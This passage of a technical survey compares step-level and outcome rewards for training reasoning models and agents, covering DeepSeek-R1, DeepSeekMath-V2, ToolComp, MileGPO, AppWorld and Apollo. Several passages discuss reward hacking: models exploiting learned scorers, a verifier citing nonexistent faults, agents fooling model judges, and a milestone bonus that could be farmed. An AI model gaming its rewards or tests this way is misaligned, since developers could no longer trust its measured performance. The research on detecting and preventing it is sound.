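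Such an estimate is noisy. With eight continuations from each point, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22, so a drop of 0.5 is probably real but a drop of 0.1 can't be distinguished from noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 150 continuations from each point. The estimate also depends on the model that writes the continuations. It will be too low for a correct line that opens a route the model can't finish, and it will miss an error that the model usually notices and repairs. Because only the final answer is checked, the estimate also misses false statements that don't affect the answer.

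Labelling solutions this way also takes a lot of computation, with 96 continuations needed for a twelve-line solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes many successors to this method, including OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by repeatedly halving the range of lines to search. If continuations from the halfway point mostly succeed, the error probably lies later, so in principle about four checks can locate it among twelve lines.

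Unlike Lightman and colleagues, Wang and colleagues used their step scores for reinforcement learning. Training Mistral-7B, a small model, on these scores raised its accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when it was trained with an outcome reward model. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8%. Step scores therefore beat the outcome reward model by about two points on both tests. However, the outcome reward model only estimated whether an answer was correct, when a program could have checked it directly.

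*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing process reward models typically failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They also did worse than language models prompted to criticise a solution step by step.

### DeepSeek's return to final answers

DeepSeek staff helped write Math-Shepherd, but the company took the opposite approach with its best-known reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, whose reward came from fixed rules. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for code, it ran tests. A second rule checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right tags, but no rule scored the reasoning itself.

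R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches without any labels for these behaviours. In one example, it stops partway through some algebra and starts to re-examine its steps.

DeepSeek avoided learned scorers on reasoning tasks because the model finds ways to exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. Both reasons also applied to outcome reward models, which DeepSeek rejected too. Its decision was therefore about learned scorers in general, and is weaker evidence against step-level feedback than people sometimes assume. DeepSeek did use reward models for general tasks such as writing, where no rule can check the answer. It used the ones trained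 on preferences only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

Process reward models have two further difficulties, both of which earlier work had met. The first is defining a correct step. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that the literature had no formal definition, and proposes that a solution reaches the right answer if every step is correct and misses it if any step is incorrect. Under that rule, a solution with a flawed step cannot reach the right answer, yet Uesato and colleagues counted solutions that did. The rule also fits poorly with a model like R1-Zero, which may write a false line, correct it, and reach the right answer. A person would label the false line wrong, but under the rule it must be correct because the solution succeeded.

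Judging a step is also difficult, even once someone has defined it. Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their step labels because some annotators disagreed too often with the others or some problems were ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues required new labellers to match the researchers' judgement on at least 75% of the trial questions, which is not very demanding for school and competition mathematics. Labelling by continuation avoids disagreement between annotators but introduces the errors described above.

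DeepSeek's result is strong evidence that final-answer rewards can be enough to teach long mathematical reasoning, but weaker evidence that accurate step feedback would have made the model worse. If a model can learn to exploit a step scorer during training, the scorer is giving high scores to bad steps, so it is not accurate.

### When outcome feedback is enough in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether outcome feedback is harder to learn from in principle, whatever the algorithm. They compared a collection of recorded runs that includes the true reward for every step with one that includes only the total reward for each run.

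Shopping receipts are a fair analogy. An itemised receipt lists every price. A receipt with only a total doesn't, but someone with enough totals from different baskets can work the prices out. Jia and colleagues do the same with runs. They find the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, fill in the missing rewards on a second batch of runs, and pass the result to any algorithm that expects step rewards. With high probability, and up to a constant factor, the error is at most

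$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here *H* is the number of steps in a run, and *n* is the number of recorded runs. |*R*| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. *C*, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the new model takes some action in some state to how often the recorded runs did.

The result holds only if a run's total reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps and the true reward function is among the candidates. The recorded runs must be independent and come from one fixed model. Every action and situation that the new model will reach must also appear often enough in those runs, because the reward for a step can't be inferred from runs that never include it.

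Under these conditions, outcome feedback is no harder to learn from than step feedback, up to a factor that grows as a power of the run's length. Jia and colleagues infer that any gap seen in practice probably comes from weaknesses in the algorithms. But that factor can still be large. If the bound is tight and coverage stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many runs to keep the same error.

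Coverage is the hardest assumption to meet for agents. Because an agent's state includes its whole record so far, two runs share a state only if they have been identical up to that point. A small change in the model therefore has a large effect on *C*. If the new model makes each of fifty actions on some path just 10% more likely, it follows the whole path about 117 times as often. Step rewards don't solve this, because the standard guarantees for learning from them need the same coverage. The theorem is a reason to doubt that step feedback has a fundamental advantage, but it offers little assurance about training on fifty-step runs.

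Jia and colleagues also proved that, with labels like Math-Shepherd's, rewarding each step by its advantage (the change it makes to the chance of success) leads to the best policy, whereas rewarding it by the chance of success after the step can lead to a worse one. Suppose, for example, that a model starts with a 0.4 chance of success and can either make an educated guess or try a hard method that it usually gets wrong but that works if carried out properly.

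| Route | Chance after line 1 | After line 2 | After line 3 | Sum of the chances | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educated guess | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 | +0.3 |
| Hard method, done properly | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | +0.6 |

Rewarding a model with the chance of success after each step favors the guess, which succeeds only 70% of the time. Using the change in that chance instead favors the method that works, because the changes always add up to the final chance minus the starting one. For the line that lowered the chance from 0.75 to 0.25, −0.5 is therefore a better and safer reward than Math-Shepherd's 0.25 or 1.

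These automatic labeling methods all use extra computation to work out where in a solution the success or failure came from. The labels contain no information beyond what the answer check already provided.

### Scoring whole proofs

A proof can't be graded by its final answer, because the conclusion is given and the task is to supply the reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often declared incorrect proofs valid. DeepSeek had gone back to judging the reasoning within a year of R1.

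The company did so without scoring individual steps. It trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and scores the proof as a whole. A proof gets 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. Mathematicians scored the first proofs, and the verifier learned to match their scores. A second model then learned to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward.

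DeepSeek trained both with GRPO. The verifier checks every line, but the training signal is a single score for the finished proof, so it can fairly be called an outcome reward.

DeepSeek had avoided an exploitable scorer in R1, but the new method depended on one, so Shao and colleagues had to guard against exploitation. A verifier rewarded only for correct scores can get full reward on a bad proof even when the fault it reports doesn't exist. They therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real. By that model's own ratings, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

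The proof writer also had to assess its own proof, and that assessment counted for 24% of its reward. If it wrote a worthless proof and accurately rated it as such, it could earn 0.24. If it rated the same proof as perfect, it earned nothing. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earned 1. The model therefore had an incentive to look for mistakes before it finished.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, and DeepSeek automated the labelling. The verifier checked each new proof many times, and a reported fault counted only if most of several further checks confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, the automated labels entirely replaced human ones. DeepSeek had cited the need for retraining as a reason against reward models in R1, but it accepted that need here.

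The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, rather than the verifier used in training. The scores depended on a search that used a lot of compute. It started with 64 proofs per problem, had the model review each one 64 times, and ran for up to 16 rounds of revision. The results show that whole-proof scores can train a very capable prover, but not that they work better than scores for each line.

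Research on single steps has also continued. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language. This avoids the need for paid experts or another model to label the steps, at least for proofs that someone can write in a form Lean can check.

### How far the precedent carries

R1-Zero's success depended on a quick, reliable check and millions of attempts. DeepSeek's settings imply about 5.3 million over the whole run, with 16 each time a question came up. Coding tasks with good tests come close to those conditions, but a market report or a week of laboratory work does not, which was Lambert's worry about very long tasks. The success of final-answer rewards in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that they will work where checking is slow or a matter of opinion.

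The case for step labels has weaknesses outside mathematics too. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models that look up documents as they reason, notes that research on process reward models has concentrated on fields where logic settles whether a step is correct. A search step also has to rest on evidence in the documents it finds, and a search that finds nothing may still have been worth trying.

Repeated continuation is also harder with agents. A model can restart a proof from line six any number of times because it needs only the preceding text. To restart an agent from step six, a developer has to restore the files, web pages and anything else the agent has changed, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. Developers who build process reward models for agents face this problem in addition to those already known from mathematics.

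The larger gap for Lambert's argument is that none of these experiments involved a user. The labellers judged whether each line was correct and whether it helped solve the problem. What they wanted didn't change, and nobody measured whether a model could take a correction from them. The experiments are therefore relevant to the credit problem but hardly at all to the argument from use.

Lightman and colleagues came closest to such a test, almost by accident. In the first phase of labelling, which produced about 5% of their data, labellers who disliked every line the model proposed could write their own, and the solution then continued from an acceptable line. Solutions often got stuck. In some, the model kept making sensible remarks that led to very little progress, and others needed constant correction. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance and the labellers only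 judged them. The model dates from 2023 and had no training in working with a partner, so the episode is weak evidence about current agents. It does illustrate how much easier it is to collect judgements of finished work than to help with work in progress.

R1-Zero gives some support to the third premise of Lambert's argument, that outcome rewards leave out things users care about. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the answer check did not penalize either problem. For the released model, *DeepSeek-R1* reports a fix that included some readable examples and a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. That reward made the model slightly less accurate, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. The reward concerned readability, but a program could compute it by counting words in the whole response, without step labels or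 human review.

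## Agents trained on machine-scored steps and agents trained on results alone

Labeling steps by repeated continuation takes little work in mathematics but much more with agents. If a developer labels a fifty-step run by having the agent finish it eight times from every point, the agent has to take about 9,800 further steps, as many as in nearly 200 complete runs. The developer also has to undo the agent's changes before each attempt.

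*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Li et al., 2026) lists further obstacles. A tool or a customer may respond differently to the same action, so the result depends on chance as well as on the agent's choice. Human labels for long runs cost too much, and a scorer trained on one kind of task often fails on another.

Interest in step scores is nevertheless strong. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, sorted 1,547 papers on long agent tasks and found throughout that a single pass or fail carries less information as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by scoring individual steps. Some train a scorer on labelled steps, some derive a score from the model's own probabilities, and some compare successful runs with failed ones.

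### A scorer trained on labelled steps

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) contains 485 questions that an agent can answer only by using several tools in sequence, such as a web search, a stock-price service and a Python interpreter. It also includes 1,731 human step labels. A model proposed a plan, then proposed steps one at a time. An annotator marked each part of a step (the reasoning, the choice of tool and the input to the tool) as correct if it was a reasonable move towards the answer. If a part was wrong, the annotator rewrote it, and the model continued from the corrected version.

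The researchers used these labels to test models as judges. Each model had to pick the better of two steps, a flawed one and its human correction. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 80% and two versions of GPT-4o scored 71% and 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may well do better than these 2024 ones. But GPT-4o also supplied the labels for the main experiment, so those labels probably contained many errors.

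For that experiment, Nath and colleagues trained an outcome reward model to rate whole runs and a process reward model to rate steps, both from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Another copy of Llama attempted each ToolComp question 50 times, and each reward model chose one run from each random set of 30. The process model chose a run with the right answer 42.7% of the time, compared with 23.9% for the outcome model. When the runs came from a Llama trained on good examples, the process model reached 60.3%, about 11 points ahead of the outcome model.

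The size of that lead depends on how the step scores become a score for the run. Nath and colleagues tried four rules with the same scorer:

| Score for the whole run | Right answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.3% |
| Average step score | 25.7% |
| Lowest step score | 23.7% |
| Product of the step scores | 23.1% |

Lightman and colleagues multiplied step scores together in mathematics, but doing the same here would have put the process model far behind the outcome model. Nath and colleagues explain that taking the lowest or average step score penalises any wrong step, even if the agent later recovers. An agent that searches for the wrong company, notices and searches again has lost very little.

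The highest score usually belonged to a step late in the run, when it is often clear from the record whether the agent has found what it needed. The best version of the process model may therefore have worked partly as an outcome model based on the last few steps. Nath and colleagues also compared the rules on the benchmark itself, which tends to overstate how well the best rule performs.

Finer scoring made the results worse. The 60.3% came from giving each step one score after the tool had responded. Leaving out the tool's response gave 55.4%, and scoring the reasoning, the tool and the input separately gave 49.5%, about the same as the outcome model. Nath and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished runs and left reinforcement learning to future work, so nobody knows whether an agent trained on these scores would have improved or learned to exploit the scorer.

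### A score from the model's own probabilities

Progress advantage, a score developed by Oh and colleagues, requires no step labels. It compares a model after reinforcement learning with a reference version from before it.

The comparison works because most reinforcement learning of language models discourages the model from moving far from the reference version, often with an explicit penalty. In state *s*, the trained model should choose its probabilities π to make this sum as large as possible:

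$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[\,Q(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right]$$

*Q* is the future reward to expect after action *a*, less any later penalties, and β sets the size of the penalty. Let *V* be the largest value that the sum can reach. The best probabilities are then

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\; e^{\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score:

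$$A^*(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Training makes an action more likely only as far as the extra reward outweighs the penalty, so the size of the change shows how valuable the action was. If the reference model gives a tool call a probability of 0.1 and the trained model gives it 0.3, the logarithm of the ratio is about +1.1. If training lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the logarithm is about −1.4. In practice, the formula applies to single tokens, and Oh and colleagues combine the token scores into scores for steps and runs.

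Earlier work had shown that in mathematics, where an action only adds text, the same ratio can represent the reward itself. That result does not hold for agents, because the next state depends partly on chance. The ratio can still represent the advantage, because *Q* already averages over the possible next states.

The score measures an action's value under the reward that the developer used in training, which may not match the task at hand. The formula also assumes that training reached the best possible model, which Oh and colleagues admit is hard to check for public models. Companies rarely publish the versions between the base model and the final one, so the researchers usually lack the true reference model and use the published base model instead.

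They measured how much worse the score works with the base model in place of the true reference. To know the true reference, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They then used the score to pick one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. The pick was always a successful attempt with the true reference, but with the base model it beat random choice by only 4.1 points. A blend of the base and final models recovered about 60% of the difference.

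Oh and colleagues tested two larger models on four sets of agent tasks. Each model made eight attempts per task, and the researchers used progress advantage to choose one. The table compares the success rate of the chosen attempts with that of single attempts in which the model always took its most likely next token.

| Tasks | Gemma4-4B, single attempt | Gemma4-4B, chosen from eight | Qwen3.5-9B, single attempt | Qwen3.5-9B, chosen from eight |
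|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls over several turns (BFCLv4-MT) | 19.0% | 19.0% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 32.0% | 45.0% | 21.0% | 42.0% |
| General tool use (AgentDojo) | 48.5% | 43.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| Airline customer service (τ²-bench) | 34.0% | 48.0% | 60.0% | 72.0% |
| Average | 33.4% | 38.8% | 54.6% | 62.1% |

All the improvement over a single attempt comes from shopping and airline service. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so Gemma's 14-point gain is seven more successes. Still, progress advantage had a higher average than every other scorer in the comparison, including trained reward models with up to 14 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, but they report that a single fixed rule also beat the alternatives.

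Other tests used progress advantage to detect failure. In customer service for a retailer, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 66% to 72% of the time, depending on the agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the figure was 85% to 90% for three of the four agents. On airline tasks, progress advantage did better than Claude for three of the four. A harder test was to find the exact step at which a group of agents made its decisive error. On one half of the benchmark, progress advantage did almost as well as a model trained for that purpose.

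Oh and colleagues did not train an agent on this score, and it isn't clear that doing so would help. The score is high wherever earlier training raised the model's probabilities, so using it as a reward could mostly raise those same probabilities further.

### Milestones from successful and failed runs

In *MileGPO*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) train agents on step scores that they get from runs GRPO collects anyway. They look for situations that more than one run of the same task reached. About 74% of steps in their two test environments began in such a situation, so they could compare what the runs did next without restarting any.

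An earlier method, GraphGPO, joined the runs into a map and scored each step by its distance from a successful finish. This gives equal scores to 54% of pairs of actions from the same situation in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and to 73% in WebShop.

MileGPO tries to break the ties by finding milestones and traps. A milestone is a situation on a successful run, and it scores higher if the runs that reach it succeed more often than the group does overall. Suppose four of eight runs succeed, and four runs pass through some situation, three of them successful. The success rate is 75% there and 50% overall, so the difference of 0.25 adds to that situation's score. The score also depends on how many successful runs passed through the situation and how well connected it is on the map. A trap appears only in failed runs, either in several of them or repeatedly in one.

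A situation can look like a milestone by coincidence, so MileGPO also checks the step that led into it. Suppose two runs entered the milestone from the same earlier point and both succeeded, while two others took a different action at that point and only one succeeded. The step's margin is the difference between the two success rates, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and it raises the milestone's score. The score shrinks if there is no such evidence, there is no sign of progress towards the finish, and few successful runs passed through the milestone.

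Each step then earns

$$r_t = c\,\gamma^{\,d(s_{t+1},\,g)} + c\lambda\,(\delta_t^+ - \delta_t^-)$$

Here *d* is the number of steps on the map from the new situation to the successful finish *g*, and γ is a discount that lowers the reward with distance. The term δ⁺ measures how much closer the step brought the agent to a milestone, δ⁻ measures how much closer it brought the agent to a trap, and *c* and λ are weights. Training normalises these rewards across steps taken from the same situation, then adds the ordinary advantage of the whole run.

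All of these scores are still calculated from final results, so MileGPO spreads the credit from a success more precisely but doesn't help much when there are no successes. If all eight runs fail, the map has no successful finish and no milestones, and MileGPO can only penalise situations that a run keeps revisiting.

Qian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the model succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 91.5% for GraphGPO and 90.2% for GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same situation. On WebShop, the figures were 78.6%, 74.8% and 76.2%, respectively.

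The baseline figures come from Qian and colleagues' own reruns. Measured against GraphGPO's published success rate of 78.7% on WebShop, there would be no gain on that task. The published figures for GRPO, which uses no step credit, are 77.9% on ALFWorld and 71.4% on WebShop, so some form of step credit probably helps on these tasks. That comparison is rough because Qian and colleagues trained their models for longer than the published settings.

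Counting every milestone and trap equally made the agent perform slightly worse than the GraphGPO reruns, with success rates of 89.7% on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% on WebShop tasks. The method also needs different runs to reach the same situations often. They do in a small text world, but two agents that have edited the same program in different ways may never reach the same situation again.

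### Training on results alone

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) presents evidence that long interactive tasks don't need step scores. The evidence comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates nine simulated everyday apps by writing and running Python code, often over dozens of turns. Tests then check the apps' final state. Earlier attempts to train small models on results alone had stalled, and researchers had added partial rewards, expert examples or libraries of skills. *Explore More, Drift Less* attributes the stall to two problems in how researchers ran the training.

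One problem is that GRPO learns nothing from a group of runs that all fail or all succeed. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *n* runs is useful with probability

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, a group of eight runs has a 34% chance of being useful, meaning that it contains both successes and failures. With 32 runs, the chance is 81%. The useful groups are also erratic when successes are rare. Under the same assumptions, 83% of useful eight-run groups contain exactly one success, and that lucky run dominates the update. With 32 runs, the share is about 40%.

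This would explain why earlier researchers found the hardest AppWorld tasks harmful and dropped them. With at most eight runs per group, those tasks usually gave no training signal, and the occasional signal they did give was noisy.

The other problem is that the agent trains repeatedly on a small set of tasks. It settles into a few habits and stops exploring around the time that most groups of attempts contain only successes and few useful groups remain.

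The remedies change the training settings without adding step scores. The researchers ran 32 attempts per task and kept the hardest tasks. They limited the length of the whole run but not of each turn, and gave a reward only if every test passed. To limit drift, they penalised distance from the original model and used each batch of runs for a single update, so the model learned from its own current behaviour. They also counted every token equally, because averaging within each run gives less weight to tokens from long runs, including runs where the agent recovers from errors.

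Trained this way, Qwen3-14B completed 79.5% of the standard test tasks on average, compared with 22.8% before training. When the researchers doubled the number of turns at test time and allowed more text, the average rose to 83.2%. A single run submitted to the public leaderboard in February 2026 scored 86.9%, the highest at the time, and 67.6% on a harder set that includes unfamiliar applications. Two later systems score higher, using much larger closed models and additional supporting software.

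The researchers then trained the model again several times with one setting changed. The table gives the loss in points from the 79.5%.

| Change | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Two updates from each batch instead of one | 17.4 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 16.4 |
| No penalty for distance from the original model | 7.0 |
| No hardest tasks | 6.0 |
| Loss averaged within each run first | 5.4 |
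| Partial credit for each test passed | 1.8 |

Each row comes from one training run, so the smallest difference may be noise. The version with eight attempts was also trained on a quarter as many runs in total, which may explain part of its loss.

*Explore More, Drift Less* treats the last row as a sign that denser rewards only made up for too little exploration. But the partial credit in that experiment is the share of tests that pass at the end of a run, which is still an outcome reward. The experiment didn't score single steps, and it didn't combine partial credit with small groups, where the paper's account predicts the largest benefit. The results show that outcome rewards can be enough for these tasks, but they don't show that step scores would add nothing.

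MileGPO and PATR, a method described below, report their gains over GRPO with groups of about eight runs. Those gains might shrink if the groups were four times larger. But larger groups mainly provide successes and failures to compare, while MileGPO assigns credit to particular steps in a successful run. An agent could benefit from both, but I know of no experiment that tests them together.

Exploration on this scale also takes many runs. Each training step used 2,880, and the 90 steps add up to about 259,000, or 2,880 attempts for each of the 90 training tasks. That is practical for simulated applications but not for the laboratory experiments that worried Lambert. Harder tasks need even more runs. By the same formula, a task that the agent solves once in 200 attempts needs about 320 runs per group to be useful 80% of the time.

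The approach did carry over to software repair. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, similar training raised Qwen3.5-9B from 31.3% to 47.9%. The training used 16 attempts per task and a small penalty for runs that produced nothing to test. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that weak tests or leaked training data explain a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, so the gain in real repair skill could be smaller than the increase in score.

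None of this training involved a user. AppWorld's roughly 100 simulated users are fictional people whose accounts and messages fill the applications, and they don't watch or correct the agent. The agent acts and the software responds until the agent stops or runs out of turns. *Explore More, Drift Less* cites a version of AppWorld built around exchanges with a user, but only as a harder benchmark for future work.

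### Step scores that decide where to spend attempts

Step scores can also guide an agent's training without serving as its reward. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them to decide which unfinished runs should get more attempts. Its method, PATR, starts with four runs, and a scorer rates each one at regular intervals. PATR splits the most promising runs into two continuations and stops a run early if its score falls far below the others or the agent keeps repeating the same action. GRPO then trains the agent on all the runs, using the usual outcome reward.

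On SWE-bench Verified, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and checked the unfinished runs every 13 steps:

| Training method | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| GRPO with independent runs | 22.2% |
| Random choice of runs to split | 24.8% |
| Splitting where the model is uncertain (ARPO) | 25.4% |
| PATR with a language model as judge | 26.0% |
| PATR with a process reward model | 27.2% |

Random splitting alone produces about half of the five-point gain over GRPO. The process reward model accounts for the other 2.4 points, or 12 more issues out of 500. Each agent had one attempt per issue, and chance alone could move its score by about two points, so the evidence that the process reward model helps is fairly weak. The score also varied with the settings: it was 24.6% when checking every 20 steps instead of 13, and 22.0%, no better than GRPO, with one pattern of splitting.

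FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, gave clearer results for the smallest model. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 succeeded 75.8% of the time with PATR, 66.5% with GRPO and 56.3% with random splitting. With the 3-billion-parameter version, PATR led random splitting by only 1.6 points. The scorer in this game used the true shortest path to the goal, which is rarely available in real tasks.

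Keeping the scorer out of the reward should make it harder to exploit. An agent that writes something that scores well gets more attempts from that point, but it still has to pass the tests to earn a reward. The scorer still affects what the agent learns, though, because PATR keeps the runs it stops early as examples of failure. If a low score stops a run that would have recovered, the agent learns to avoid what it did in that run. Li and colleagues make this less likely by stopping runs only when the score is very low, and including the stopped runs improved the results with both scorers.

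### Gamed scores and absent users

MileGPO is designed to correct the fault that Karpathy found in outcome rewards, but none of these experiments properly tests his warning that agents learn to fool model judges. ToolComp and progress advantage only rank or assess runs, MileGPO counts real successes, and PATR uses its judge to choose where to continue. OpenClaw-RL, which learns from the response to each action, does train on step rewards from a model judge.

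An agent can still game a reward that doesn't come from a judge. Part of MileGPO's reward gives an agent a bonus for moving towards a milestone but doesn't penalize it for moving back, so in principle the agent could leave a milestone and return to collect the bonus again. The advantage for the whole run discourages this, since an agent that wanders may never finish.

Better credit assignment can't show whether training should include feedback like a user's. The agents in ALFWorld, WebShop and SWE-bench get their instructions at the start and work alone. The customer-service tasks include someone who replies to the agent, but Oh and colleagues measured only whether the task succeeded.

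The success of outcome training on AppWorld weakens the case for using step scores to handle long runs, at least where agents can easily make many attempts and a program can check the result. It doesn't affect Lambert's argument, which is based on how people use models, because nobody intervened during the AppWorld runs.

ToolComp's annotators came closest to doing so. They rewrote a bad step and let the model continue from there, much as a user might. But they were building a correct sequence of steps to a known answer, and Nath and colleagues did not measure how well the model used the corrections.

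## People stepping into long runs to produce training data

ToolComp's annotators corrected single steps in fairly short tasks. In *Interaction As Intelligence Part2*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had people comment on runs that lasted many hours, then trained an agent on those runs. Their method, Apollo, is probably the closest published match to the human intermediate supervision Lambert's comment suggests.

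Fu and colleagues wanted training data for AI research tasks, such as designing a loss function or building a dataset and training a model on it. An expert could do the whole task and record every action, but that might take days or weeks. A developer could instead let an agent try alone and keep the successful attempts, but on specialised tasks there may be almost none. In Apollo, the agent does the work and a person gives occasional advice.

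### How Apollo collects and filters a run

The annotator sees the history of the run, the latest terminal output, recent file changes and web searches, and can type a message at any time, but the agent never has to wait for one. The system holds the message until the agent finishes its current action, then adds it to the result the agent reads next, tagged as coming from a real user.

Annotators chose when to check on the agent. They might check every ten minutes while it wrote a training script, every six hours while the training job ran, and not at all while they slept. Fu and colleagues report that one person could supervise an agent this way for more than 30 hours. The researchers encouraged annotators to give general advice. If the agent had trouble preparing data, for example, the annotator should teach it to find the required format in the software's readme rather than give it a finished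 script.

The resulting run still contains the mistakes that prompted the advice, and ordinary imitation would teach the model to repeat them. Apollo therefore gives every action a mask *m* of 0 or 1 and minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \,\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

An action with a mask of 0 adds nothing to the loss, so the model doesn't learn to produce it. But the action stays in *s*, the record that later actions depend on, so the model can still learn to recover from it. Suppose the agent writes a script that generates text with a slow library, the annotator recommends a faster one, and the agent rewrites the script. The first script gets a mask of 0 and the second gets 1.

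Simple rules mask any action that produced an error message. A language model reviews the remaining actions and masks those that conflict with what the annotator later said.

### Results on 20 research tasks

Two annotators guided Claude Sonnet 4 through 18 training tasks. Fu and colleagues don't say how many runs this produced. They used the runs to fine-tune GLM-4.5, an open model, and tested the fine-tuned model on *InnovatorBench*, a benchmark from an overlapping team (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025). Its 20 tasks come from published AI research. A score near 0 means no improvement on a baseline, and a score near 80 means matching the reference solution. Nobody advised the agent during the test.

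| Model | Average final score |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 before training | 11.85 |
| Trained with masking but no advice | 12.66 |
| Trained with advice but no masking | 18.46 |
| Trained with both (Apollo) | 21.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, which produced the runs | 24.01 |

Apollo's score is 84% higher than the untrained model's and 73% higher than that of the version trained without advice. The paper's abstract gives the second gain as 28%, which doesn't match the results table.

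The trained model also waited longer for jobs to finish. In one task, the original GLM-4.5 waited only 30 or 60 seconds at a time and stopped a job while the software was still loading, while the trained model let the job finish. On average, the original stopped improving after about 4 hours of work, and the trained model after about 16.

### Separating the advice from the filtering

Advice added 9.2 points when both versions had masking, and masking added 3.4 points when both had advice. Fu and colleagues did not train a version with neither, so the results can't show whether masking helps without advice.

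The two are also hard to separate because the filter reads the annotators' messages. Its instructions also contain human expertise, telling it to remove actions that use the slow library, leave processors idle, or edit a file without first checking its contents. So the version trained "without interaction" still benefited from people's knowledge, in the form of general rules. But a filter can't get the agent to replace a bad action with a better one, as an adviser can. On one test task, the version trained without advice still chose the slow library and took 31 hours.

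Of the 9.2 points gained from advice, 4.1 come from five data-augmentation tasks. GLM-4.5 averaged 25.5 on those tasks before training and 6.9 after training on Claude's unaided runs, while Apollo averaged 23.3. On these tasks, advice mostly prevented the damage caused by training on unaided runs.

Masking's benefit comes almost entirely from the three loss-design tasks. On the other 17, the average is 21.9 with masking and 21.4 without. The score on one loss-design task rose from 22.90 before training to 75.69 at Apollo's best, while Apollo scored zero on the other two. The evidence for advice is more robust, since advice still raises the average from 13.5 to 21.9 when those three tasks are excluded.

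The experiment was small, with 20 test tasks and two annotators, and the scores have no error bars. Ten of the 18 training tasks use the same background papers as the benchmark, although the assignments differ. The trained model may therefore have become better at this kind of research without becoming much better at long tasks in general. However, the task with the largest gain gives some evidence of transfer, because it relied on a software framework absent from the training tasks.

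The advice may also have worked because of its timing, since Apollo's annotators could respond to what the agent was doing. In a separate test without any training, Wu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a hint containing the reference solution at the start of each task. Its average score fell from 24.01 to 13.88. It did better on loss and reward design but worse in the other four categories. They attribute the lower scores to coding errors it made while trying to reproduce the solution.

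### Training the agent to act as if someone had told it

Apollo appears to leave the annotators' messages in the training runs. If so, GLM-4.5 learned partly how to act after receiving advice, but received none in the test. *Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this mismatch by removing the advice during training.

They start with an agent whose prompt includes hints, such as descriptions of its tools and examples of good practice. They then train the same model to behave the same way without most of those hints. Next, they run the trained agent, look at its failures, and write a description of each kind of mistake and a hint that corrects it. A language model uses the description to find every step where that mistake occurred.

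In one task, for example, the agent had to list the institutions behind a research paper and forgot to remove duplicates. The researchers' software goes back to that step, adds the hint "Remember to remove duplicate institutions", and has the model produce a new action. Training then aims for

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \approx \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, h)$$

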